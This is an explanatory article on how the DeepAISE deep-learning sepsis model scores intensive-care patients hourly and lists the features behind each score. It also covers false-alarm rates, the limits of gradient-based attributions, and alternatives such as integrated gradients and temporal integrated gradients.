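# Explaining deep-learning sepsis alerts: hourly lists of the features behind a risk score

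## Sepsis risk scores and the demand for reasons

A sepsis risk score is a computer model's estimate of the chance that a hospital patient will develop sepsis within a set number of hours. The model takes its inputs, called features, from the patient's electronic record and recalculates the score at regular intervals, often every hour. When the score crosses a chosen threshold, the hospital's software sends staff an alert. Some systems include a feature list with the alert, showing the few inputs that contributed most to the score, such as a fast breathing rate, a low platelet count or recent surgery.

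Simple scoring rules make it easy to list the features behind a risk score. But deep-learning models pass their inputs through layers of learned calculations that nobody can read directly, so researchers need a separate method to work back from the score to the inputs. DeepAISE, a deep-learning model from Emory University and UC San Diego, produces a new list of its top features every hour.

### Sepsis and the Sepsis-3 definition

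*The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection", meaning that the body's reaction to an infection injures its own organs. Estimates of the toll differ widely. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international treatment guideline, gives about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer estimate of 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths for 2021.

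Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays low, drugs that raise it. According to the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines*, patients with probable or definite sepsis, or with possible septic shock (in which the circulation fails), should get antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour of recognition. For possible sepsis without shock, the guideline panel suggests a rapid investigation first, then antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. If infection is unlikely and there is no shock, it suggests holding off on antibiotics and watching the patient.

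The panel rates the certainty of the evidence for all of these time limits as very low. Early observational studies linked longer delays to higher mortality, and strong recommendations followed, but the relationship remains controversial, according to *When might we consider using the newer β-lactam agents as empirical therapy*. Predicting sepsis therefore has a plausible benefit, but the size of that benefit is unknown. Another argument for prediction is that sepsis is hard to spot early, when its signs overlap with those of other kinds of deterioration, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* points out.

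To train a model, researchers need to know which past patients had sepsis and when it began. No laboratory test establishes this. Singer and colleagues estimate that only 30 to 40% of cases are culture-positive. Their working criteria, known as Sepsis-3, instead require a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score.

SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, grades six systems (lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys) from 0 to 4 each. A drop in platelet count from normal to 90,000 per microlitre adds two points, and so does a rise in creatinine, a marker of kidney function, from normal to 2.5 mg/dL. Among hospital patients with suspected infection, those with a SOFA score of two or more had a roughly 10% risk of dying.

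Researchers inferred "suspected infection" from what clinicians ordered rather than from a finding about the patient. *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis* (Seymour, Liu and colleagues, 2016), which tested the criteria on 1.3 million hospital encounters, looked for an antibiotic paired with a culture of blood, urine or another body fluid. If the antibiotic came first, the culture had to follow within 24 hours. If the culture came first, the antibiotic had to be ordered within 72 hours. The earlier of the two events marked the onset of infection.

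The rule suits research because a program can apply it to any set of time-stamped records. It does not require anyone to find a microbe, so a model's training label partly reflects clinicians' behaviour. Clinicians also cannot apply the rule at the bedside as events unfold, because a culture taken on Monday may become the "onset" only when a doctor orders an antibiotic on Wednesday. A model trained on such labels learns to estimate, from the record so far, whether the completed record will meet the criteria.

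### Scoring a patient every hour

Hospital data arrive unevenly. A bedside monitor measures heart rate continuously, while a laboratory may report creatinine once a day. *DeepAISE* (Shashikumar, Josef and colleagues, 2019) divided each patient's intensive-care stay into one-hour bins and computed 65 features for each bin. These included clinical measurements such as heart rate and arterial pressure, laboratory results such as haemoglobin and creatinine, and details of the person or setting such as age and type of care unit. Mou and colleagues list further sources that other models use, including drug records, fluid balance, raw monitor waveforms, clinical notes and chest X-rays.

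Each hourly score estimates the risk that sepsis will begin within a prediction window, usually the next 4 to 24 hours. A longer window gives staff more time to act but makes the prediction harder. A window is positive if sepsis begins within it and negative otherwise. For example, if a patient enters intensive care at midnight and meets the Sepsis-3 criteria at 18:30, a four-hour window is positive for the scores at 15:00, 16:00, 17:00 and 18:00, and negative for every earlier score that day.

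Even patients who develop sepsis thus contribute mostly negative windows, and most patients contribute only negative ones. Shashikumar and colleagues assumed that 8% of intensive-care patients develop sepsis after arrival, at a median of 23 hours, and that the model predicts six hours ahead. On those assumptions, typically only 1 to 2% of windows are positive, and this low rate determines how people experience working with an alert system.

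### Why most alerts are false

The score is a number, so someone has to choose the threshold at which it triggers an alert. Sensitivity is the share of positive windows in which the score crosses the threshold, and specificity is the share of negative windows in which it stays below. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but causes more false alerts, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls.

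The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a model's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0. Seymour and colleagues call values of 0.7 to 0.8 adequate, 0.8 to 0.9 good, and 0.9 or above excellent.

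None of these measures depends on how common positive windows are. The positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that turn out to be true, depends on it heavily, and it is the figure that staff experience. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 93%, and 2% of windows are positive. Out of 10,000 windows:

- 200 are positive, and the model raises an alert in 80% of them, which makes 160 true alerts.
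- 9,800 are negative, and the model raises an alert in 7% of them, which makes 686 false alerts.
- The positive predictive value is 160 / (160 + 686), or about 19%.

Four in five of the model's alerts are false, even though most readers would call the model accurate. If half the windows were positive, 92% of the same model's alerts would be correct. Results from case-control studies, which compare similar numbers of septic and non-septic patients, can therefore mislead. Shashikumar and colleagues warn that algorithms tuned to such balanced data tend to produce many false alarms in real use.

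Moving the threshold does not remove the problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (Bignami, Berdini and colleagues, 2025) describes two models near opposite ends of the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) by Giannini and colleagues rarely raised a false alarm but missed most cases. A 2020 model called EASP caught most cases but produced many false positives. The table applies the published rates for these two models and DeepAISE to the same 10,000 windows. Because the rates come from different patients and different ways of counting, the rows illustrate the trade-off but do not rank the models.

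| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 93% | 160 | 686 | 19% |
| Giannini's random forest | 26% | 98% | 52 | 196 | 21% |
| DeepAISE | 85% | 80% | 170 | 1,960 | 8% |
| EASP | 90% | 64% | 180 | 3,528 | 5% |

Shashikumar and colleagues report a "false alarm rate" of 0.20, meaning one minus specificity: the model raises an alert in 20% of negative windows. Readers could easily confuse this with the share of alerts that are false, which is 92% in the table.

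Simpler tools have the same problem. NEWS2, an early warning score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs, had a sensitivity of 73.1% and a specificity of 81.6% in a study of 221,429 ambulance records that Prescott and colleagues cite. Its positive predictive value was 6.5%. The panel still recommends NEWS2 and similar scores for screening in hospital. It makes no recommendation on artificial intelligence and asks for comparative studies. Azevedo, Myatra and Hammond (2026), in *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice*, expect that prediction models may enter later guidelines as decision aids, once prospective studies have validated them.

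A 20-bed ward with hourly scoring produces 480 scores a day. At the rates of the worked example, about 41 of these would trigger alerts, of which some 33 would be false. Many would be repeats for the same patient, and a rule that silences the alarm for a few hours after someone has checked would cut the number. Still, people who keep answering false alarms start to answer more slowly, or stop. This is called alarm fatigue, and it also puts the patients with true alerts at risk. When staff do act on a false alert, the harms that Shashikumar and colleagues mention are extra mental load on clinicians, unnecessary antibiotics and the spread of resistant bacteria.

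### What staff want to know when an alert fires

A nurse who knows that most alerts are false has to decide which ones justify going to the bedside, and a score alone is little help. If the screen also shows that the score rose because of a breathing rate of 32 and a falling blood pressure, the nurse can check both at once. The breathing sensor may have slipped, or the team may already know about the blood pressure and have explained it. If neither is true, the patient may need a doctor. This is the practical argument for giving reasons, and Shashikumar and colleagues make a similar one when they offer DeepAISE's top features as a "rationale for alerts". Whether the reasons improve decisions has to be tested by experiment.

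The list is built from attributions. An attribution is a number that measures how much one feature, at a given time, contributed to a particular risk score, according to some method. For a patient with a score of 0.30, a method might assign +0.12 to the breathing rate, +0.08 to lactate (a blood marker of stressed tissue) and −0.03 to a normal temperature. Positive numbers mean that the feature raised the score, and negative numbers mean that it lowered the score. The software sorts the numbers and shows the largest few. Two methods can give different numbers for the same patient and the same model.

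An attribution shows which features moved the risk score, but bedside staff usually want to know what is wrong with the patient and what to do. For example, if breathing rate tops the list for a man two days after abdominal surgery, staff learn that it moved his score the most, but they still have to work out what is wrong and decide how to respond.

This may be a correct account of the model, which turned the man's faster breathing into a higher score. It would be just as correct if he had no infection and the alert were false.

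The list does not show what is wrong with the patient. Fast breathing after surgery can come from pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung, pain or anxiety, and doctors have to tell these apart by examination and tests. Prescott and colleagues insist that no single biomarker or diagnostic test should rule sepsis in or out.

What to do depends on how likely an infection is, whether the man is in shock, and what harm the treatment could cause. The list contains none of this, and treating its features as targets would be a mistake. A sedative that slowed his breathing might well lower his risk score but would do nothing for pneumonia.

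The field's vocabulary makes it easy for a hurried reader to confuse the causes of a risk score with the causes of the illness. Shashikumar and colleagues, for example, write of the "top features" behind a score in some places and the "top causes" in others, where they mean causes of the score.

### From AISE to deep networks

Sepsis risk scores came with lists of reasons before the field adopted deep learning. *An Interpretable Machine Learning Model for Accurate Prediction of Sepsis* (Nemati, Holder and colleagues, 2018) presented the Artificial Intelligence Sepsis Expert (AISE), developed on more than 31,000 intensive care admissions at two Emory hospitals. AISE computed 65 features every hour, predicted sepsis 4, 6, 8 or 12 hours ahead with an AUC between 0.83 and 0.85, and listed the most significant contributing factors.

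AISE used a modified Weibull–Cox model, a type of survival model, which estimates how soon an event is likely to happen. In its ordinary form, such a model calculates a patient's momentary risk of sepsis, H(t), as

H(t) = H₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₆₅x₆₅)

Here H₀(t) is the baseline risk shared by all patients, each x is the value of one feature, and each β is a fixed weight set in training. Every feature has its own term in the sum. If the term for lactate is the largest, lactate did the most to raise this patient's risk above the baseline, and anyone with the weights can check each term by multiplying two numbers. The drawback is that a given rise in temperature adds the same amount to the sum whether the patient is 30 or 80 and whether surgery was yesterday or a month ago, unless an expert has hand-written features that combine temperature with age or time since surgery.

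Deep networks remove that restriction. DeepAISE keeps the survival formula but applies it to quantities that a neural network computes from all 65 features over the hours so far. In its developers' tests, it reached an AUC of 0.90 four hours ahead and beat a plain Weibull–Cox model on the same patients. Each computed quantity may mix lactate with age, temperature and overnight events, so the formula no longer has a separate term for lactate. A list of reasons for such a score has to be a post hoc explanation, computed by a separate procedure after training. The list therefore depends on that procedure as well as on the model.

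## How DeepAISE lists its top features every hour

DeepAISE calculates a risk score by passing 65 features through a neural network that retains information from the patient's earlier hours, then converting the network's output into a probability of sepsis. To choose which features to list, the software calculates how sensitive the score is to each one, multiplies that sensitivity by the feature's value, and selects the features with the largest products. Shashikumar and colleagues described this method in a preprint. *Generalizable Models for Prediction of Physiological Decompensation*, the lead developer's doctoral dissertation (Shashikumar, 2020), contains the full equations.

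### From 65 features to a probability

The software first puts all the features on one scale. It subtracts the feature's average in the Emory training data from each value, then divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread. If the average heart rate were 85 with a standard deviation of 15, a heart rate of 115 would become +2 and one of 85 would become 0. The developers used the Emory averages for patients at other hospitals too, so 0 always means the average for intensive care at Emory.

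When a measurement is missing, the software carries the last value forward. For example, it enters a 6 a.m. creatinine result into the model again every hour until the laboratory reports a new one, so a laboratory value on an afternoon feature list may be many hours old.

The standardised values enter two stacked layers of gated recurrent units (GRUs). Each layer holds 100 numbers as its memory and revises them every hour. Without a memory, a network would treat a heart rate that has stayed at 110 all day exactly like one that has just climbed there from 80, unless someone had added a separate feature for the trend. At hour t, a GRU layer combines the current features x_t with its memory from the hour before, h_{t−1}:

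z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t−1} + b_z)

r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t−1} + b_r)

h̃_t = tanh(W_h x_t + r_t ⊙ U_h h_{t−1} + b_h)

h_t = z_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) ⊙ h̃_t

Training sets the weights W, U and b. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The third line produces a candidate memory, h̃_t, from the new features and as much of the old memory as the reset gate r_t lets through. The last line blends the old memory with the candidate, in proportions that the update gate z_t controls. If one entry of the old memory is 0.8 and its candidate is −0.5, an update gate of 0.9 gives a new entry of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.67, close to the old one. A gate of 0.1 gives −0.37, close to the candidate. Because the gates depend on the patient's data, the network can keep some information for days and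 drop other information within an hour.

The second GRU layer does the same with the first layer's memory as its input. A fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, then turns the result into another 100 numbers, written f(x_t).

These numbers take the place of the raw features in the Weibull–Cox formula that the older AISE model used. The hazard, or momentary risk of sepsis, m hours from now is

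H(m) = H₀(m) × exp(βᵀf(x_t)), with H₀(m) = (ν/λ)(m/λ)^(ν−1)

Here βᵀf(x_t) is a weighted sum of the 100 numbers. In the baseline hazard H₀, the scale λ sets how slowly risk accumulates, and the shape ν sets whether the hazard rises (ν above 1), falls (ν below 1) or stays level over the coming hours.

A hazard is a rate, so the model adds it up over the prediction window. For a window of m hours, the total is (m/λ)^ν × exp(βᵀf(x_t)). The probability that the patient doesn't develop sepsis during the window is S(m) = exp(−total), and the risk score is 1 − S(m).

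With invented values of λ = 200 hours and ν = 1, the baseline total for four hours is 4/200 = 0.02. A patient whose weighted sum is 0 gets a score of 1 − exp(−0.02), or 2%. For a patient whose weighted sum is 2, the total is 0.02 × exp(2) ≈ 0.15 and the score is 14%. With a twelve-hour window, the same patient's score is 36%. The developers tested windows of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 hours.

Training adjusts all the weights together, from the GRUs to λ and ν, to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible under the model. Each training batch held 1,000 patients, 10% of them septic, but only 5.6% of the Emory patients developed sepsis during the study period. The model's scores may therefore be too high, and a score of 14% does not necessarily mean that 14 in 100 similar patients will develop sepsis.

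### Accuracy in three patient groups

Shashikumar reports results for two Emory hospitals in Atlanta, two UC San Diego hospitals and MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston medical center. The table gives them for test patients, with the alert threshold set to catch 85% of positive windows.

| Cohort | Patients | Developed sepsis | AUC, 4 hours ahead | Specificity, 4 hours ahead | AUC, 12 hours ahead |
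|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emory | 25,820 | 1,445 | 0.90 | 80% | 0.88 |
| UC San Diego | 18,752 | 1,073 | 0.88 | 77% | 0.85 |
| MIMIC-III | 40,474 | 2,276 | 0.87 | 75% | 0.83 |

(The San Diego sepsis count is uncertain. A breakdown of the same patients in the dissertation adds up to 1,373.)

The developers fine-tuned the Emory model by continuing its training on 80% of each of the San Diego and Boston cohorts, then tested it on the remaining 20%, so those figures don't show how it would perform at a hospital that used it without further training. In a test that was stricter in one respect, they trained the model on Emory patients from 2014 to 2017 and tested it on patients from 2017 to 2018. The AUC was 0.88 and the specificity was 75%. Shashikumar and colleagues took the AUC as a sign that changes in patients and practice had not hurt the model's performance, but at that specificity it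 raises false alerts in 25% of negative windows instead of 20%.

The developers checked whether DeepAISE did little more than track the SOFA score, since a rise in SOFA is part of the definition of sepsis. They used a simpler network that received only the change in SOFA. Its AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance, and adding fixed details such as age, sex and weight raised it to 0.68.

Accuracy also varied with how much laboratory data a patient had. In San Diego, the AUC was 0.916 for the third of patients with the most missing results and 0.871 for the third with the fewest. Only 2% of the first group developed sepsis, compared with 11% of the second. Doctors probably order fewer tests for patients who look well, and a model can easily rank these patients as low-risk.

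The published versions differ more in scope than in results. The preprint covered only Emory and MIMIC-III, with a false alarm rate of 0.26 on MIMIC-III. According to Bignami and colleagues' summary, the later journal article gives rates from 0.20 to 0.25. The preprint also compared two definitions of sepsis onset by estimating how earlier antibiotics would have affected survival. The dissertation omits this analysis.

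### The relevance score

The gradient of the risk score with respect to a feature, written ∂Y/∂x, is the rate at which the score Y changes when that feature rises slightly and everything else stays the same. DeepAISE's relevance score multiplies the gradient by the feature's standardised value:

relevance score = x × ∂Y/∂x

Researchers call this attribution method gradient times input. Shashikumar took the idea from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect an image classifier's output. Di Martino and Delmastro (2022) note in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* that gradient-based methods need only one or a few passes through the network. That is little enough computation to run them for every patient every hour.

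The gradient gives the effect of a small change in a feature on the score. Multiplying it by x estimates how much of the score comes from the feature's distance from zero, which is the Emory average. The method therefore compares every patient with the average Emory patient, who serves as the reference input.

A toy model with three features makes the arithmetic visible. Its score is

Y = σ(−2 + 0.5 × breathing rate − 0.4 × platelets + 1.5 × temperature)

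One patient has fast breathing (+2), a low platelet count (−1.5) and an exactly average temperature (0). The sum in brackets is −0.4, so the score is 0.40. In this model, each gradient is the feature's weight multiplied by Y(1 − Y), which is 0.24 for this patient.

| Feature | Value | Gradient | Relevance score | Fall in Y if the feature were average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | +2.0 | +0.12 | +0.24 | 0.20 |
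| Platelets | −1.5 | −0.10 | +0.14 | 0.13 |
| Temperature | 0 | +0.36 | 0 | 0 |

Breathing rate ranks first and platelets second. The platelet value and its gradient are both negative, so their product is positive, which means the low count raises the score. Temperature gets zero because its value is zero, even though the model is three times as sensitive to temperature as to breathing rate. If this patient's temperature rose by one standard deviation, the score would rise from 0.40 to 0.75.

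The zero is defensible if the list is meant to show how the patient differs from the average. It doesn't help a nurse who wants to know which measurement to watch, because the list omits the one that could change the score most. The average intensive-care patient is also sick, so an abnormality that most patients share gets little relevance. Many patients are sedated, for example, so a fully alert patient differs from the average and may have "alertness" listed as a contributor.

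The relevance scores in the table add up to 0.38, but setting both breathing rate and platelets to average would lower the risk score by only 0.28, from 0.40 to 0.12. So relevance scores are not shares of the risk score, though some other attribution methods produce numbers that do add up.

### What plus and minus mean

A feature is a positive contributor when its value and gradient have the same sign, and a negative contributor when they have opposite signs. In the toy model, an unusually high platelet count would be a negative contributor.

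Shashikumar reasons that resetting a positive contributor to the average should lower the score, so the model should miss more cases but raise fewer false alerts. Resetting a negative contributor should do the reverse. This holds if the score keeps rising or keeps falling all the way from the patient's value to the average. But the gradient gives only the slope at the patient's value, and the score may change direction before it reaches the average. Suppose a feature adds (x − 1)² to the risk, so that risk is lowest one standard deviation above average. A patient at +1.5 has a gradient of +1 and a relevance score of +1.5, but resetting the feature to the average would raise the term from 0.25 to 1.

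Gradient times input can also count the effect of a combination of features twice. Shashikumar and colleagues point out that a low temperature and old age are together a greater risk than either alone, and they list the ability to learn such combinations as one of DeepAISE's strengths. If a model contains the term −0.3 × age × temperature, and a patient has an age of +2 and a temperature of −1.5, the term adds 0.9 to the risk. Gradient times input gives the full 0.9 to both age and temperature, because removing either would remove the whole effect, so they would look like two separate reasons on the screen.

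The survival layer does not affect the order of an hour's list because it multiplies all the gradients for that hour by the same positive number. A twelve-hour score from the same trained network would therefore have the same top features as a four-hour score.

Shashikumar and colleagues define the relevance score using the gradient "with respect to all input features" but do not specify which hours the gradient covers. The network has a memory, so the risk score at noon depends on the heart rate at nine as well as at noon. If the gradient covers only the current hour, a fever from last night could raise the risk score without appearing on the list.

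### One patient's hour and the whole population

Di Martino and Delmastro's survey distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single prediction, from global ones, which concern the whole model. DeepAISE has both. The local list ranks one patient's features for one hour, and staff see a version of it on screen. The developers compiled the global list afterwards to see which features the model generally relied on.

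For the global list, the DeepAISE team z-scored the relevance scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. They kept features with z-scores above 1.96 and reported the ten that appeared most often across patients and hours. With a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.04, for instance, a relevance score of 0.10 becomes 2.25 and is kept, while one of 0.08 becomes 1.75 and is dropped. The cutoff comes from the bell curve, where 95% of values fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Relevance scores need not follow a bell curve, so the cutoff is best read as a filter for unusually large values and not as a test of statistical significance.

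Shashikumar and colleagues looked at septic Emory patients in the ten hours before onset. The top features often included recent surgery, length of stay in intensive care, heart rate, white blood cell count, temperature and the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. Phosphorus also appeared, and the developers cite earlier research linking low phosphorus to sepsis. They present this agreement with known risk factors as validation of the model's "clinical interpretability".

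The agreement is reassuring, since a list headed by bed numbers would have suggested a fault in the data. But it is weak evidence of faithfulness, meaning that the list correctly describes the model's calculation, because a method could produce medically sensible lists that do not. The analysis also covers only patients who later developed sepsis. Most alerts are false, issued for windows in which no sepsis follows, and different features may drive them.

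The plus and minus signs in the published chart of the global list are easy to misread. They show the direction of the gradient, not the sign of the relevance score. Platelets in the toy model, for example, would have a minus sign in this chart even for a patient whose low count had raised the risk score.

A patient's local list can differ from the global one because the same value means different things in different circumstances. A high white cell count is common just after an operation, so it may add less to the score then than it would a week later. Shashikumar and colleagues illustrate a local list with a patient who developed pneumonia while on a ventilator. As the risk score rose, the top features included the oxygen and carbon dioxide levels in arterial blood, blood acidity and the Glasgow Coma Scale. The first three are consistent with failing lungs, and the developers say the model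 detected an early decline in breathing. But they chose this case knowing the diagnosis, and the same measurements can be abnormal without an infection.

### The masking test

The developers also tested whether the relevance scores identify features that matter to the model. They used masking, which here meant replacing a feature's value with the population average, and measured how far the AUC fell. If the relevance scores are informative, masking highly ranked features should hurt the model more than masking others. They compared three ways of choosing ten features:

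- In the random version, they masked ten arbitrary features at each hour and repeated the procedure 100 times.
- In the global version, they masked the same ten features for everyone, choosing those most often in the top ten during the ten hours before sepsis.
- In the local version, they masked the ten features with the largest relevance scores for that patient at that hour.

The researchers ran the global and local versions separately for positive and negative contributors on the Emory test set of 5,165 patients, 287 of whom developed sepsis.

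Random masking barely changed the AUC, which was 0.899 (interval 0.886 to 0.901) against 0.90 for the intact model. Many of the 65 features overlap, such as systolic and mean blood pressure, so the model can lose ten of them without performing much worse. Local masking lowered the AUC significantly more than global masking did. Shashikumar and colleagues conclude that the globally important features may explain an individual score poorly.

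That conclusion is sound, and it supports showing staff a fresh list for each patient instead of one standard list. The test is less informative about the quality of the relevance score, because the local version has a built-in advantage. Replacing a value with the average changes nothing if the value is already average. For any given patient, the global ten will include many such values, but the local ten never include an exactly average value. A method that ignored the model and picked each patient's ten most extreme measurements would share some of this advantage, so it would have been a harder comparison than random features.

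The AUC also summarizes thousands of patient-hours at once. A large drop shows that the lists generally contain influential features, but it does not show that a particular list is right or that its first three items belong ahead of the next seven. More generally, masking can create combinations of values that no real patient would have.

### The flip-card display

DeepAISE's display serves a tele-ICU, a centre where nurses and doctors monitor intensive-care patients remotely. The developers asked the centre's nurses in early 2017 what they needed and built the screen around their tasks: assessing patients, judging sepsis risk, talking to the bedside team and getting a physician to start treatment.

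Each patient appears as a square card, and the software sorts the cards by risk score. The front shows the score and its change over the past hour. Clicking a card flips it to show the top contributing features, such as temperature, heart rate and platelets. The cards also help staff divide up and keep track of their work. Each card starts in a column labelled "Under Observation". A nurse can drag it to "Snoozed Alarms" after reviewing a patient who needs no immediate action, and to "Treatment Initiated" once treatment begins.

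In the preprint, Shashikumar and colleagues report that all five tele-ICU nurses found the display more usable after the team added the top features and workflow functions. They say the clearer presentation of the model's findings had the greatest effect on users' satisfaction.

The nurses' answers cannot support a claim about the feature list alone, because the two additions were introduced together. The nurses may have valued the sortable, draggable cards and had little use for the reverse side. There were also only five nurses. Even in a random sample, five favourable answers out of five would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a true approval rate as low as 48%. This sample was not random, and some of the nurses may have been judging their own suggestions, since nurses at the centre had helped to design the display.

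Usability is a limited measure, because a nurse may like a display whose lists misdescribe the model or make a false alert look convincing. To learn whether the list helps, researchers would have to give some staff the score alone and others the score with the list, then compare how quickly and correctly they respond to true and false alerts. The developers did not run such a comparison for DeepAISE. They moved on to a successor, COMPOSER, which went into use in two San Diego emergency departments, according to UC San Diego's *Study AI Surveillance Tool Successfully Helps to Predict Sepsis Saves Lives*.

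## Methods for attributing a score that changes over time

DeepAISE's relevance scores take little computation, but they rely on the slope at the patient's current values and don't add up to a fixed total. Attribution is even harder for a model with memory. After 24 hours with 65 features, 1,560 values may have influenced the current score, so a method has to attribute the score to hours as well as features.

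Several other methods do this. They differ mainly in what they compare the patient with and how often they have to run the model.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how gradients can miss a feature's contribution, using the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives x no credit, even though f would fall to 0 if x did. A risk score can flatten in the same way. Once lactate is very high, a further rise may not change the score, and lactate could then be missing from the feature list of a patient whose score it had raised.

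Their remedy is to move from the reference input to the patient in small steps and average the gradient along the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the risk score, x is the patient's input and x′ is the reference input, which most papers call the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes in a straight line from x′ to x. In the example, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in f.

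For any number of features, the attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the three-feature toy model from the previous section, setting breathing rate and platelets to their averages lowered the score by 0.282. Gradient times input gave them 0.24 and 0.14, which add up to 0.38 and so overstate their combined effect. Integrated gradients gives them 0.176 and 0.106, which add up to 0.282.

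Integrated gradients also corrects two other faults of gradient times input. When low temperature and old age jointly added 0.9 to the risk, gradient times input credited each with 0.9, whereas integrated gradients credits each with 0.45. In the example where risk was lowest when a feature was one standard deviation above average, gradient times input gave the feature +1.5 for a patient whose risk it had lowered. Integrated gradients gives it −0.75, the actual change in risk.

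For a time series, the input is the whole grid of hours and features, and the output is a signed number for every cell. The software replaces the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total, although a recurrent translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Developers can use completeness to check the result. If the attributions don't add up to the difference in scores, the sum needs more steps.

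Completeness guarantees that the attributions add up to the right total, but not that their division among features is the only reasonable one. Sundararajan and colleagues also acknowledge that the method does not describe interactions between features or the logic of the network. In the age and temperature example, staff would see two moderate contributors and no sign that they mattered only together.

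### Choosing the reference input

Every attribution of this kind explains why a patient's score is higher than the score of a reference input. For image classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the reference, because it contains no objects and gives a score near zero. Intensive care data have no obvious equivalent, since a record of all zeros would describe a patient without a heartbeat.

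DeepAISE uses the average intensive-care patient, who is already sick, as its reference. If the average heart rate is 85 in intensive care and 70 in healthy adults, a patient at 85 gets no attribution for heart rate with DeepAISE's reference, but may get a positive one with a healthy adult as the reference. Both are valid, but a list based on the healthy adult would be full of abnormalities common to patients on the unit.

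An "average" baseline can mean two things. Di Martino and Delmastro describe SHAP, a popular method, as comparing each prediction with the average prediction over a dataset. Other methods compare it with the prediction for an average input, which can be quite different. For example, if a model computes x², and x is −1 for half the patients and +1 for the other half, the average prediction is 1, but the prediction for the average input is 0.

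With time series, the usual reference repeats the same average values every hour, so it also removes every trend. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) points out that the path from such a reference to the patient's record scales the whole record at once. If a patient's standardised heart rate climbed from 0 to 2 overnight, it climbs from 0 to 1 at the halfway point, and any fever or drop in blood pressure is halved too. The calculation therefore never tests what would happen if only the climb disappeared. Some of the intermediate records may also be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's gradients there may be meaningless.

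TIMING, their 2025 variant of integrated gradients, keeps parts of the record intact. It randomly picks blocks of consecutive hours, scales only those blocks towards zero, and leaves the real values elsewhere. For the feature d at hour t, it computes

x_{t,d} × average of ∂F(α(M ⊙ x) + (1 − M) ⊙ x)/∂x_{t,d}

where M is a grid of ones in the chosen blocks and zeros elsewhere. The average runs over α and over random masks that include the cell. Because the software draws one new mask for each step along the path, TIMING needs about as many gradients as ordinary integrated gradients, and took 0.04 seconds per patient record in the developers' test. It gives up completeness, so the numbers no longer add up to a difference in scores.

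Jang and colleagues tested TIMING on a GRU that predicted death from MIMIC-III records. They replaced the 50 highest-ranked input cells with zeros, one after another, and added up the absolute changes in the prediction. TIMING scored 0.366 and integrated gradients 0.342, each with a standard error of 0.021. When they used averages instead of zeros, the scores were 0.177 and 0.172. TIMING's advantage was much larger on some other data, such as industrial boiler readings, but on hospital records it is too small to make integrated gradients obsolete.

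### Explaining a rise in the score

A nurse who already knows that a patient is sicker than average may only want to know what has changed since the last visit. Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues built a reference input for this question in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (2019). The reference matches the patient's record up to the clinician's last visit. After that, it repeats each feature's last value from before the visit.

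Suppose a patient's temperature is 99°F at noon, 100.1°F at 1 p.m., 100.2°F at 2 p.m. and 100.9°F at 3 p.m. To explain a rise in risk between 1:30 and 3 p.m., the method applies integrated gradients between this record and a reference of 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1°F, which repeats the 1 p.m. reading at 2 and 3 p.m. The path between the two records crosses the fever threshold of 100.4°F, where the risk score may be most sensitive. A plain gradient at the final temperature could miss that threshold.

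The reference also keeps the timing of every measurement and changes only the results. Doctors order more tests when they are worried, so a model can learn to treat the existence of a test as a sign of risk. Because the patient's record and the reference contain the same tests at the same hours, that effect cancels out. If the score was higher because someone had ordered four lactate tests in an afternoon, the list will not show it.

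The researchers tested the method, which they named temporal integrated gradients, on a model that predicts death in hospital. A doctor and two medical students reviewed 40 alerts and judged whether the laboratory results and vital signs each method picked indicated deterioration. The reviewers accepted 57% of the top three picks from temporal integrated gradients, 31% of those from plain gradients limited to recent hours, and 24% of random picks.

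In one patient with presumed sepsis, the predicted risk had risen from 62% to 86%. Temporal integrated gradients selected low urine output, a diastolic blood pressure of 55 and a mean pressure of 74. Both pressures were only somewhat low, but they had been 72 and 95 for hours beforehand. A simpler statistic selected a temperature of 102.8°F and an oxygen level of 100%, although the patient had already had a fever and the oxygen level had not changed.

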